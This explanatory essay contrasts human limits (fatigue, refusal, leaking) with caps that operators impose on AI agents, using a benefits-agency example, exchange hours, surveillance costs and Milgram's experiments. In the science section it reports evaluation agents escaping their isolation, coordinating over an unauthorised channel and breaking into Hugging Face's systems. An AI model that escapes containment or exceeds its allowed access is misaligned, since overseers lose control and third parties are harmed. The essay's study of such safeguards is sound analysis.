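# Intrinsic and imposed friction: human limits, designed limits on AI agents, and who can remove them

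## Human limits as unplanned safeguards, and the argument about AI agents

Friction is anything that makes an action slower, more expensive or harder to carry out, whether or not anyone intended it. A rule that a payment needs two signatures is friction, and so is the delay when the second official has gone home for the night. Courts, ministries, banks and scientific journals have always depended on people, who tire, work at a limited pace, disagree with one another and sometimes refuse. Nobody designed these limits as safeguards, but they have provided a good deal of protection because a harmful order takes time and many people to carry out.

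AI systems now do some of this work, and many human limits do not apply to them. Designers therefore propose substitutes, such as a cap on how many actions a system may take in a day, a compulsory delay before a large action, or a rule that no system may check its own work. The worry is that someone has to add and maintain these substitutes, which makes them imposed friction, whereas a clerk's need for sleep is intrinsic friction that nobody has to add or maintain.

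The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot can tell an official whether a claimant seems eligible for a benefit, whereas an agent can open the file, compare it with a tax record, cancel the payment and send the letter. The developer is the company that trains the model the agent runs on. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agents and sets their permissions, such as which databases they may open and how often they may act. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, similarly distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build on its models and the users who interact with what the operators build.

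Governments are already buying AI. The US executive branch's own inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026). That figure covers AI in general, not just agents.

### A benefits agency, with clerks and with agents

Suppose the head of a benefits agency issues an unlawful order to cancel 100,000 claims. The agency has 200 clerks who can each process 25 files a day, or 5,000 in total, so the order would take them 20 working days, or four weeks. AI agents with access to the same files could finish in an hour, at about 28 cancellations a second.

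The four weeks the clerks need give people time to object and courts time to act. On the first morning a clerk tells her supervisor that she thinks the order is illegal. By the end of the first week 25,000 people have lost their payments, and some of them have called a lawyer or a newspaper. If a judge halts the cancellations at the end of the eighth working day, the agency has to restore 40,000 claims, but the clerks never reached the other 60,000. Agents would have cancelled all 100,000 before the judge ruled. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes this as a general problem for courts. When government acts faster than a judge can issue an injunction, the people it has injured must seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to get, especially from the federal government, and may not repair the harm.

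Each clerk handles 25 files a day because a file takes about twenty minutes, not because anyone chose that rate so that judges could keep up. The same limit also slows good causes. If a new head wants to restore all 100,000 claims, the clerks need 20 days for that too.

### Refusing, leaking and dragging one's feet

The twenty-day delay would be a much weaker safeguard if the clerks did the work and said nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues list reasons why government staff sometimes resist. Their interests differ from the president's. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and a later administration might prosecute them if they obey an illegal order. They also have moral and political commitments. If 50 of the 200 clerks refuse, the daily total falls to 3,750 and the order takes nearly 27 working days, unless the head finds 50 replacements, which is hard to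 do quietly.

Leaking an order takes even fewer people, since one clerk with a copy is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib as scandals that came to light because employees or officers spoke up.

Officials can also limit a president without openly refusing an order. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) draws on his time as a Justice Department lawyer to argue that the real limit on American presidents has been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Civil servants can stall a directive, misread it, or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman expected this to frustrate Dwight Eisenhower, a former general: "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army." Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) compares the number and continuity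 of public servants to ballast that keeps a new leader from turning the ship at once.

Legislators have relied on human limits without writing them into the law. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors had too little time to pursue minor violations. A system that detected and pursued every violation would produce far more punishment under the same statutes than Congress intended.

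O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect AI agents to resist by default. They expect builders to optimise government systems for obedience and for keeping secrets unless the law requires otherwise. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) adds that one wicked human official does limited damage, whereas one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

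A developer can train a model to refuse. Askell and Carlsmith write that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that this need acted as a "natural check" which advanced AI could remove. They want Claude to regard itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even if Anthropic asks. This is what Anthropic wants its training to achieve, and they warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Unlike a clerk's refusal, Claude's would exist because a developer decided to train it.

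### States that depend on people

The benefits agency is a small example of what Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) claim about whole states in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states stay roughly in line with what their people want partly because of explicit channels for public input, such as elections, and partly because states cannot function without people. They suspect that the second reason matters more. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever the rulers might have preferred.

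Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this makes a government depend on its population. A government that badly mistreats the groups its forces come from risks a coup, or soldiers who stand aside while someone else overthrows it. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as organisations or as individuals. Officials, too, interpret the law when they apply it, and their discretion softens many rules in practice. If AI systems took over these jobs, the government would depend less on its population.

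As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues offer the "rentier state", which lives largely off revenue such as oil money. Because it needs less tax from its citizens, it has less reason to answer to them. The comparison is useful because it shows dependence weakening without AI, but it covers only part of the claim. Rentier states still need human officials and soldiers, and they spend money to keep them loyal. No state has yet run without people, so nobody has observed the full effect. Dependence on people also did not prevent the worst things states have done, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that people have carried out murder and genocide for an ideology. They claim only that such regimes still relied on human beings, who kept some influence over them, and that the regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

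### Errors that differ from person to person

People also protect institutions by making different mistakes. Suppose the agency head's order were lawful but vague, and told staff to cancel claims from anyone with "undeclared income". Some clerks would count a birthday gift as income and others would not. This would be unfair to some claimants, but a supervisor sampling files or two neighbours comparing letters could notice the inconsistency. A single model processing 100,000 files would tend to interpret the phrase the same way each time, so there would be no inconsistency to reveal a mistake.

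Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that errors may not become more varied as models improve.

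Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a pool, around 20 percent got no interview. This gap overstates the contrast with human recruiters, who share many prejudices and so don't rank applicants independently at random. Some of the agreement between models is also legitimate, since an applicant who fits no job should be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues cite a direct comparison with people, but it covers creative tasks rather than mistakes. In it, Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

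Models from rival companies also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Some of the models' answers may reflect outcomes already in their training data, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

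### Institutions built around human workers

In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that designing institutions for agents needs to become its own field of research, because human institutions grew up around human capacities and constraints, and agents change those constraints. He also argues that making each agent well-behaved will not be enough, because the rules under which agents interact also shape what they do together.

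Törnberg's main case is science. Writing a paper used to take a lot of work, and scientists reviewed one another's papers partly because of professional norms and concern for their reputations. Reviewers also brought partly independent knowledge. An agent can produce papers far faster than anyone can check them. Its operator can copy or replace it, so it may escape a bad reputation, and a panel of agents may all miss the same flaw. Törnberg proposes rules that are meant to restore the safeguards human scientists provided. Operators would have to earn credits through adequate reviewing before they could submit papers, and editors would pick reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He does not assume that these rules will work, and proposes testing them on matched populations of agents.

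*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the related point that, in markets, contracts and lawsuits depend on knowing who the other party is, and that agents do not yet have the registers that establish this for people and firms.

Törnberg opens with an incident that shows why he wants tests. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, supposedly isolated from one another. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. Roughly 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation. The isolation was an imposed limit, and the agents got round it without anyone at OpenAI deciding to remove it.

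Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) extend this idea to whole societies in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They argue that slow feedback and institutional friction gave people with incompatible aims decades to muddle along, and that advanced AI would shrink that margin for error. Their claim is sweeping and they don't measure the margin, but the mechanism is the same as in the benefits agency, where a mistake that unfolds slowly leaves time to correct it.

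### The argument in four steps

The obvious repair for the benefits agency is a rate limit, a cap on how many actions the agents may take in a given time. Set it at 5,000 cancellations a day and the order takes 20 working days again. The judge who rules at the end of the eighth day again saves 60,000 claims. (The cap restores the time but not the 200 people, any of whom might have objected or leaked.)

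But the agency is the operator, so its head can have the cap raised to 100,000 before giving the order. By contrast, if the head had told the clerks to cancel 500 files a day each, they would still have managed about 25.

Generalised, the argument runs as follows. To "lift" a limit means to end it by a decision of someone able to end it.

1. Those who run institutions cannot switch human limits off.
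2. Whoever controls AI agents can lift the limits on them.
3. Competition rewards lifting those limits.
4. So nobody can rely on imposed friction in the way that institutions relied on human limits.

The claim about human limits applies to people only while they hold the job, since replacing them with machines is different from making them tireless. The claim about control covers both operators, who can only configure a model, and developers, who can also retrain it. Competition can also be a motive for lifting a limit, and a less sinister one than the agency head's. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up, and expect states to face similar pressure from rival states. The argument extends that reasoning to caps and delays.

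The conclusion is comparative, and caps are still useful. If a software fault makes the agents cancel claims at random, a daily cap of 5,000 limits the first day's damage to 5,000 claims. The head's ability to raise the cap doesn't matter in this case, because the head has no wish to raise it. The argument concerns cases where the person who can change the setting also has a reason to change it.

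## What makes a friction intrinsic or imposed

A friction is intrinsic when it comes from the actor's own nature, like a clerk's need for sleep. It is imposed when someone adds it on purpose and keeps it in place, like the benefits agency's cap of 5,000 cancellations a day. Keeping the cap in place matters as much as adding it, because it disappears if the technicians forget to copy it into next year's software.

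Both definitions concern a friction's origin, which does not by itself determine how easily someone can remove it. People often infer one from the other, assuming that sleep is permanent because nobody designed it, or that the cap is easy to remove because somebody typed it in. Both conclusions are right, but the same reasoning fails for encryption, which is designed, yet may permanently prevent a thief from reading a stolen laptop's contents. The argument about AI agents relies on a link between origin and ease of removal, so it helps to keep the two separate until there is evidence that they go together.

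The word "friction" has competing definitions too. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) describe it as resistance that slows things down. They want regulators to add some of it to online services as a means to other goals, much as a town puts speed bumps on some residential streets. They contrast this usage with that of the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who uses "friction" to mean creating barriers to things that citizens would otherwise do. Taken literally, Calo's definition covers only imposed friction, since someone has to create the barrier. It would exclude a clerk's need for sleep, so the broader usage is better suited to a comparison with human limits.

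### Fences and filing cabinets

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that where no law protects people's privacy, much of the protection comes from "structural constraints", physical or technological barriers that make some conduct difficult or expensive. He calls a constraint explicit if someone built it to restrict conduct, such as a fence around a field or the encryption on a file. A latent constraint is a by-product of the physical or technological state of the world.

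Surden gives paper court records as an example. A typical case can generate hundreds or thousands of documents, each tens or hundreds of pages long, and some of those pages contain social security numbers or bank details. Anyone could ask to see them, but they had to travel to the records office, request the files from a clerk and read through them. If a case had 500 documents of 40 pages each, and a page took half a minute to read, the search would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. Hardly anyone did this on a large scale, so the people named in the files had protection that nobody had planned. They lost it when courts put searchable documents on public websites. Surden argues more generally that new technology tends to erode such latent constraints.

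Explicit structural constraints are imposed frictions. Latent constraints overlap with intrinsic friction because nobody designed either, but a latent constraint may lie in the actor's surroundings. The court search was slow partly because people read slowly, which is intrinsic to them, and partly because paper files can't be searched by keyword. The benefits clerk who needs twenty minutes for a file might need only twelve with a better computer. Some of what looks like a human limit is therefore a limit of the tools, and the strictly intrinsic part is whatever would remain with the best tools available.

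Surden also explains that legislators overlook latent constraints because few people ask what prevents unwanted conduct as long as something does. He warns against reading the absence of a law as a decision to leave people unprotected. If a legislature never limited how fast an agency may cancel benefits, it probably had no reason to consider the question while clerks did the work, rather than having decided that any speed was acceptable.

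A deliberate replacement can improve on a latent constraint because, as Surden points out, structural constraints block harmless and useful conduct along with harmful conduct, and policymakers who replace one can aim more precisely. For example, a cap can apply only to cancellations, whereas the clerks' pace also delays the restoration of benefits.

Fences and software rules also differ from laws in how firmly they hold. Surden calls this "violability", the degree to which people can do the forbidden thing despite the constraint. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a penalty later. Economists calculate the expected cost by multiplying the penalty by the chances of detection and conviction. With a $300 fine, a one-in-fifty chance of detection and a one-in-two chance of conviction, speeding costs the driver $3 on average. If the car's computer caps its speed at 100 miles an hour and the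 driver cannot get around the cap, the driver cannot choose to go faster and risk the fine.

Even a constraint this firm may not last. The cap on the agency's agents blocks the 5,001st cancellation every time while it is on, but the head can have it switched off in a minute. The head has no power to repeal a statute against unlawful cancellations, although the statute by itself blocks nothing.

### Four regulators, and how easily each one changes

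Surden builds on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose *The Law of the Horse* (1999) names four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. The state threatens to punish people who break the law, and the community does the same for norms. Markets regulate through prices. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, including the parts that other people made. Lessig's examples include his inability to see through walls and a highway that separates two neighbourhoods. In cyberspace, the equivalent of architecture is software and hardware, which he calls "code".

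Law, norms, prices and physical limits all constrain a clerk who has been ordered to do something unlawful. A court might punish her for carrying out the order, and her colleagues might stop having lunch with her. Her overtime costs the agency money, and she can work on only one file at a time. An AI agent cannot go to prison and has no friendships at work to lose. Law and norms still constrain the people who run it, but the constraints on the agent itself are mostly prices and code.

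Surden prefers the word "structure" because "architecture" might suggest that somebody intended the result. Lessig's category deliberately includes both constraints people made and constraints they found, because it sorts constraints by how they affect the person who meets them. A wall blocks someone in the same way whether a builder or a glacier put it there, but its origin may matter a great deal to someone who wants to remove it.

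Lessig addresses that second concern in *The Constitution of Code* (1997), where he calls constraints "plastic" if people can readily change them. He says in a footnote that physical constraints, like laws and norms, may or may not be plastic, and gives the example of a car blocking his driveway. The car stops him as surely as a wall would, but someone can move it. He thinks norms and physical surroundings are relatively hard to change offline, while law is easier. Code is unusual because programmers can rewrite it, yet it has the force of a physical barrier. Most users, for example, can't choose to ignore a password screen.

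In 1997 the US Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act, which Congress had passed to keep pornography away from children online. Lessig (1998), in *The Laws of Cyberspace*, argues that the judges treated anonymous access as part of the internet's nature, when it was only how the code worked at the time. He calls this mistake the "error of naturalism". At the University of Chicago, people could plug in any machine and go online anonymously, because the provost, a free-speech scholar, had said they should. Harvard admitted only registered machines and could trace what they did, though both networks ran on the same basic internet protocols.

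It is also a mistake to assume that people can easily undo whatever they made. Removing a highway takes more than a decision to do so. Encryption, which Surden classes as an explicit constraint, can be nearly impossible to undo without the key. These examples don't show that a cap on AI agents is durable, since a cap is far more like a password screen than a highway. But design alone doesn't explain the cap's weakness, which comes from the fact that the person it restrains can also change it.

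### Desirable inefficiency

Computer scientists usually try to remove friction, but sometimes they add it deliberately. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples. The stock exchange IEX sends all trading messages through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds, to counter the advantages of high-frequency traders. An iPhone locks the user out after a mistyped password, and for longer with each further mistake. One proposal against spam would make the sender's computer solve a puzzle before each email went out, which would be trivial for an email to a friend but a heavy burden for someone emailing ten million strangers.

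Their definition starts from efficiency in the computer scientist's sense. An efficient system solves a problem correctly while using as little time, energy, space or money as possible. A desirably inefficient system falls short of that standard on a "basic problem" to address a related "enhanced problem". Success on a basic problem can be tested mechanically, such as by checking whether an email arrived intact within a set time, while defining success on an enhanced problem takes human judgment, values or discretion. For the phone, the basic problem is to give a user access to the data, and the enhanced problem is to keep thieves out while still letting in a forgetful owner. For IEX, the basic problem is to pass information between the exchange and traders, and the enhanced problem is to prevent unfair trading, which people must first define.

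Ohm and Frankle accept that economists will see none of this as inefficient, and will regard the coil of cable as an efficient way to run a fair market. They still call such designs desirably inefficient because engineers can always point to a faster solution to the basic problem that somebody chose not to use. The definition also requires human judgment, which keeps it from covering every compromise. A large car that burns more fuel to carry more cargo is not desirably inefficient, because the buyer is only trading one mechanical measure, fuel, for another, cargo.

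An enhanced problem can still have a measurable solution. Someone in France who fears American surveillance may want messages to take a slower route that avoids the United States, and a program can check whether the messages did. Ohm and Frankle still count this as desirable inefficiency because the reason for the detour is a judgment about surveillance.

Ohm and Frankle leave out two groups of systems. The first is anything non-digital, so they treat a speed bump as a precursor, not an example. The second is systems that slow a computer only to match human speed. A computer could run a virtual car race too fast for anyone to play, so the game slows it down. Ohm and Frankle compare this to the software that lets a fast computer work with a slow printer, with the human player in the printer's place. The delay makes the game usable but doesn't serve fairness, trust or a similar value. They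 admit that their position is "nuanced" and note that the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who wants to protect room for people's everyday lives, might include such cases.

This exclusion is hard to apply to AI agents, because limits on agents may copy human speed for different reasons. If the benefits agency sets its cap at 5,000 a day so that a supervisor can read the list of cancellations as it grows, the case looks like the racing game. If it sets the same cap so that a court can stop an unlawful order in time, the basic problem is to process cancellations, and the enhanced problem is to process only lawful ones, which takes judgment. The same line of code falls inside or outside the definition depending on why someone wrote it, and real agencies have mixed motives. A supervisor who can follow the list might also notice that the order is illegal.

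When comparing frictions with human limits, a friction's source matters more than its purpose. The cap is an imposed friction in both versions, and so is the delay in the racing game. Desirable inefficiency is best understood as a subset of imposed friction, found in digital systems where the delay serves some value beyond making a machine convenient to use.

### Closing time on the stock exchange

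A stock exchange's closing time is an intrinsic limit if trading stops because the traders go home, and an imposed one if a rule requires it. The New York Stock Exchange was closing by rule long before electronic trading. According to *NYSE General Info*, a page on the market-data site TradingHours, the exchange used to open at ten in the morning and close somewhere between two and four, perhaps whenever business ran out. In May 1887 it fixed its hours at ten to three on weekdays and ten to noon on Saturdays.

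The exchange still repeatedly adjusted the rule to human limits. When it gave up Saturday trading, Time reported that one reason was that brokerage houses had trouble finding people willing to work on Saturdays. The governors made up for the lost session by keeping the exchange open half an hour later on weekdays, until 3:30. Emory University dates the change to 29 September 1952. From June to December 1968, the exchange also closed on Wednesdays because clerks could not keep up with the paperwork from a surge in trading.

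The closing hour was an imposed friction in all these years, since the exchange set and enforced it. But the reason for it was an intrinsic friction, the limited amount of work the clerks could do. If the governors had kept the market open on those Wednesdays in 1968, they would have had no more clerks, and the backlog would have grown. Lifting an imposed limit achieves little while the human limit behind it remains.

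By late 2026 much less of the rule was left. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange's Arca platform and others were due to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, at 9 p.m. Eastern time on 6 December. That is 115 hours a week, compared with 27 under the New York Stock Exchange's 1887 rule and 27.5 under its 1952 rule. The exchanges would still close at weekends and on holidays. They would also close for an hour each day from 8 p.m., but this break would be for system maintenance and no longer for the traders' benefit.

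The main reason for the change was demand from overseas investors, who are awake at different hours. Traders in the United States have been slow to trade overnight. They could already do so through some brokerages and private venues, but ABC News noted that overnight trading made up only 0.8 percent of trading volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1 percent in 2021. The low volume on private venues may understate how much people will trade overnight on the main exchanges, but it suggests that people can keep to daytime trading even after the rule that enforced it is gone.

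### An AI model's own limits

AI agents have intrinsic friction too, because every step they take requires computation, which uses time and electricity. Ohm and Frankle point out that running time, power and storage are all scarce and expensive, even now that computers are everywhere. Google's data centres used as much electricity in 2010 as 200,000 homes. An operator can add a delay to a model's computing time, but no setting reduces the computing time itself to zero, because the computation produces the answer.

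This friction is nevertheless easy to get past. Suppose an agent needs 30 seconds of computing to cancel a claim. One copy running without a break would need about 35 days to cancel 100,000 claims, longer than the 20 working days the agency's 200 clerks would need. But the agency can run 834 copies at once and finish within an hour. If each cancellation costs five cents, the whole order costs $5,000 however many copies share the work. Each copy still takes 30 seconds per claim, so the agency has bypassed the limit, meaning that it has got the result without being held up by the limit or changing it.

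An agency can bypass a clerk's limits by hiring more clerks, but recruiting and training them takes longer than starting more copies of a program, and each new clerk is another person who might object. Faster algorithms and chips also loosen a model's limits, although the total work it can do still depends on how many machines the agency can obtain. A shortage of computing power could slow an agency considerably, just as a shortage of clerks would, but there would be no clerks to witness the work.

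An intrinsic friction can be a poor safeguard. Computing time is as intrinsic to a model as tiredness is to a person, but an operator with a modest budget can make it almost irrelevant.

### Professional ethics and trained reluctance

A friction is not imposed merely because someone instilled it deliberately. A tax inspector may refuse to look up her neighbour's income because teachers, supervisors and colleagues taught her that scruple, some of them on purpose. If deliberate teaching made it imposed, then professional ethics, good manners and most of what people learn at school would be imposed too.

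Under the other half of the definition, someone has to keep an imposed friction in place, but an ethic can persist after the people who taught it have retired or died. The inspector carries it with her into a new office under a new boss. Her colleagues reinforce it to some extent by disapproving of those who break the code, but this is what Lessig means by the decentralised punishment behind norms, and no single official could call it off. Even the inspector may find that she can't drop the scruple when it becomes inconvenient. A learned ethic therefore seems to become intrinsic to the person who has absorbed it, provided that it would survive the end of any enforcement. If an employee follows the code only because an auditor is watching, the friction is imposed.

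A reluctance that a developer trains into a model is harder to classify as intrinsic or imposed. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power. If the training works, the reluctance is in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, rather than in a separate setting. In that sense it is part of the model, and a finished copy will refuse without being reminded. But the company put the reluctance there deliberately, has to train it into each new model, and can train it out again.

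The agency head only operates the agents and has to work around their reluctance, much as with a stubborn member of staff, but for the developer it is a design decision that can still be changed. Lessig's remark about login screens also applies here. He wrote that users experience code as they experience nature, although the people who write it can change it.

On balance, it makes sense to classify a model's trained reluctance as imposed, because the developer who added it still controls whether it continues. An official's ethics also come from deliberate training, but the law school that taught her has no comparable control over her, and it could not remove the scruples of thousands of graduates within a month. The two cases differ more in whether the trainer can remove the friction than in its origin, which is a problem for anyone who wants the labels "intrinsic" and "imposed" to settle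 how far a safeguard can be trusted.

### Four parts of ease of removal

The ease of removing a friction is a better guide to how much protection it gives. That ease depends on who can lift or bypass the friction, what they must spend or give up to do so, how fast they can do it, and how visible the removal is to others.

Who can remove a friction matters most when it is supposed to restrain that same person. The agency head controls the cap on the agents, whereas a trader who wants to buy shares at midnight does not control the exchange's hours. Removing a friction can have political as well as financial consequences. A politician may lose an election for abolishing a popular safeguard but may face no consequences for abolishing an unpopular one. Speed matters because a limit that takes six months to lift gives a court or a newspaper time to react that a one-minute change does not, but they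 can use that time only if the change is visible to them.

The answers can differ between lifting a friction and bypassing it, as exchanges' closing hours show. EconoTimes' *Several U.S. Exchanges Target 23-Hour Trading From Dec. 6* (2026) reported that two smaller exchanges, MEMX and 24X, had made their longer hours conditional on approvals and on the readiness of market infrastructure. Such an exchange cannot lift its closing time by itself, but some investors had been bypassing the closing time for years by trading privately. The table compares closing hours with trained reluctance.

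| | Exchange closing hours | Reluctance trained into a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | The exchange can lift them, in some cases only with approval. Investors can bypass them through private venues. | The developer can lift it by retraining. An operator can bypass it by using another model. |
| **Cost** | Longer operation and systems that support it. For investors who bypass, a thinner market. | Training and testing for the developer. For the operator, the cost of switching. |
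| **Speed** | Slow to lift, because approvals and infrastructure come first. Quick to bypass where a private venue exists. | As long as retraining and release take. An operator with a second model ready could switch the same day. |
| **Visibility** | High. Exchanges publish their hours, and the press reports changes in advance. | Low. Outsiders learn of it only if the company announces it or they test the model. |

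The entries for the model reflect a judgment about a typical case and would change with the circumstances. An agency whose files work with only one supplier's model would find switching slow and expensive. If a second supplier is available, the agency's head can replace the model with a more compliant one without persuading any developer to retrain anything, and the people whose benefits the agency cancels would have no obvious way to find out about the switch.

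## Whether human limits can be removed after all

The argument about AI agents starts from the claim that people who run institutions cannot switch off human limits. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute. The head of the benefits agency can order the clerks to stop sleeping, but they will fall asleep anyway. Doubling their shifts would at most double each clerk's output to 50 files a day, and fatigue would probably keep it lower. Cancelling 100,000 claims would still take at least ten working days, whereas agents without a cap need an hour.

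The claim that human limits can't be removed is weaker for refusal than for fatigue. A threat of dismissal won't make a clerk read ten times faster, but it may persuade her to sign a letter she believes is illegal. Of the 50 clerks who refuse on Monday, some might give in by Thursday. Even so, the head has to win them over one at a time, and can't tell how many still object and are waiting for a chance to call a newspaper.

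But the head only needs 100,000 claims cancelled, and there may be a way to do that without tireless or obedient clerks.

### Lifting a limit and bypassing it

Lifting a limit means ending it by decision, while bypassing it means getting the result without encountering it. One test is whether the same actor, doing the same work in the same way, would still run into the limit afterwards. If the head raises the cap on the agents, the 5,001st cancellation of the day goes through, so the head has lifted the cap. When courts put searchable documents online, they let people bypass slow reading, but anyone who still read through the paper files at the records office was as slow as before.

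A limit is lifted only when someone with the necessary authority decides to lift it, and an investigator can later ask who decided and why. Bypassing a limit may require only a decision about something else, such as a plan to shorten the queue at the records office. The people who approve that plan may never have thought of slow reading as a form of protection, so they may give it up without deciding to.

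Only someone who controls a setting can lift it, but anyone with enough money and the right tools can try to bypass it. A ban on lifting a limit therefore doesn't prevent a bypass. If a statute fixed each clerk's workload at 25 files a day, the agency could obey it and still process more files by buying AI agents.

The head of the agency can restore a cap in a minute. Restoring the protection that clerks gave might require recruiting and training 200 people, although each of them would already have the same limits as the earlier clerks.

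### The cost of following a suspect

New technology has often let people get around human limits. Surden argues that latent constraints, the barriers that nobody designed, are more vulnerable to sudden loss than legal rights are. These barriers exist because an act takes money or effort, and many new technologies reduce how much it takes. The constraints tend to be all or nothing. Hardly anyone does something while it is expensive or difficult, and once it becomes easy, nothing else may prevent it. In 2007 he gave the example of sequencing a stranger's DNA without permission to learn which diseases they might develop. Only the expense prevented this, and he called the constraint fragile. Companies now sell genetic tests by post.

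Surden compares this kind of loss to the repeal of a privacy law. After a repeal, it is clear that legislators have taken away a right. A cheap new technology can have the same effect without a vote, and the public often realizes it had an interest to protect only after the protection has eroded. This contrast is slightly overstated, since a law can also lose its effect without a vote if the police stop enforcing it. But campaigners can still point to the text of an unenforced law. They have no such text for court files, because the protection came from how tedious the files were to search and was never written down.

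The US Supreme Court faced a loss of this kind in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Investigators had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored its movements for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. Five thought tracking him for that long invaded his privacy, whether or not anyone had touched his car. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because weeks of surveillance took a large team.

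Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates what it costs federal agents to follow a car secretly around the clock. It puts an agent's time at $50 an hour. Covert pursuit takes five cars with an agent in each, because a single pursuing car is easy to spot and can easily lose its target. With a "beeper", a hidden radio transmitter that agents can detect from a few miles away, two agents in one car are enough. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, and the service costs about $40 a month. Agents can get a phone's location from the phone company without leaving the office, and Sprint charged $30 a month for this in 2009. The hours in the table follow from these assumptions.

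| Method | Agents' time over 28 days | Average cost per hour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 3,360 hours | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a beeper | 1,348 hours | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | 4 hours | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from Sprint | None | $0.04 | $30 |

Most of the cost of following a car is the agents' time. Following one for four weeks would fully occupy about 17 agents working 50 hours a week. The beeper cut the cost by a little more than half, but somebody still had to sit in the car all night. The tracker cost about 295 times less than the beeper because nobody had to be there. It did not remove any human limit, since agents still need sleep and can follow only one car at a time. It also meant that two people, instead of 17, knew about the operation and might have asked what it was for.

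These rough estimates leave out the price of the equipment and the time it takes to study the location records, so in 2014 the speed at which people could read those records could still have been a limit. Software has since taken over some of that work. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes the company Flock Safety's system, which scans 20 billion vehicles a month. Its AI looks for matches and alerts police officers within seconds.

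Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a new technique as an invasion of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of the technique it replaces, though they concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Under their test, the tracker would invade privacy but the beeper would not, which matches how the Supreme Court treated the two on public roads. Judges who notice a bypass can thus replace the lost practical barrier with a legal rule. But that rule is an imposed friction, and someone has to keep enforcing it.

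### Keeping the victim at a distance

Most people find it hard to hurt someone in front of them. A manager can't remove that reluctance with an order, but can arrange the work so that the victim is somewhere else.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran experiments in 1961 and 1962, most of them at Yale University. An experimenter told each participant to give another person, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer. The learner was working for Milgram, and the shocks, which appeared to rise to 450 volts, were fake. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6 percent of the 740 participants continued to the maximum.

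Milgram ran four versions, each with 40 men, in which he varied how close the teacher was to the learner. When the learner was in another room and did not cry out, 26 teachers went to 450 volts. When they could hear his protests through the wall, 25 did. The number fell to 16 when the learner sat in the same room, and to 12 when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand against the shock plate.

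Dividing up the task also made a large difference. When the participant only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. But when two other teachers, who were secretly working for Milgram, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the maximum.

These rates suggest how much a manager could gain by rearranging an office, without replacing the clerks or changing their consciences. Suppose the agency's 200 clerks refused at the same rates as Milgram's participants. If each had to hold the claimant's hand while cancelling the claim, 140 would refuse, and the order would take the other 60 about 67 working days. If the clerks only read out names and a contractor pressed the button, 15 would refuse and the order would take 22 days.

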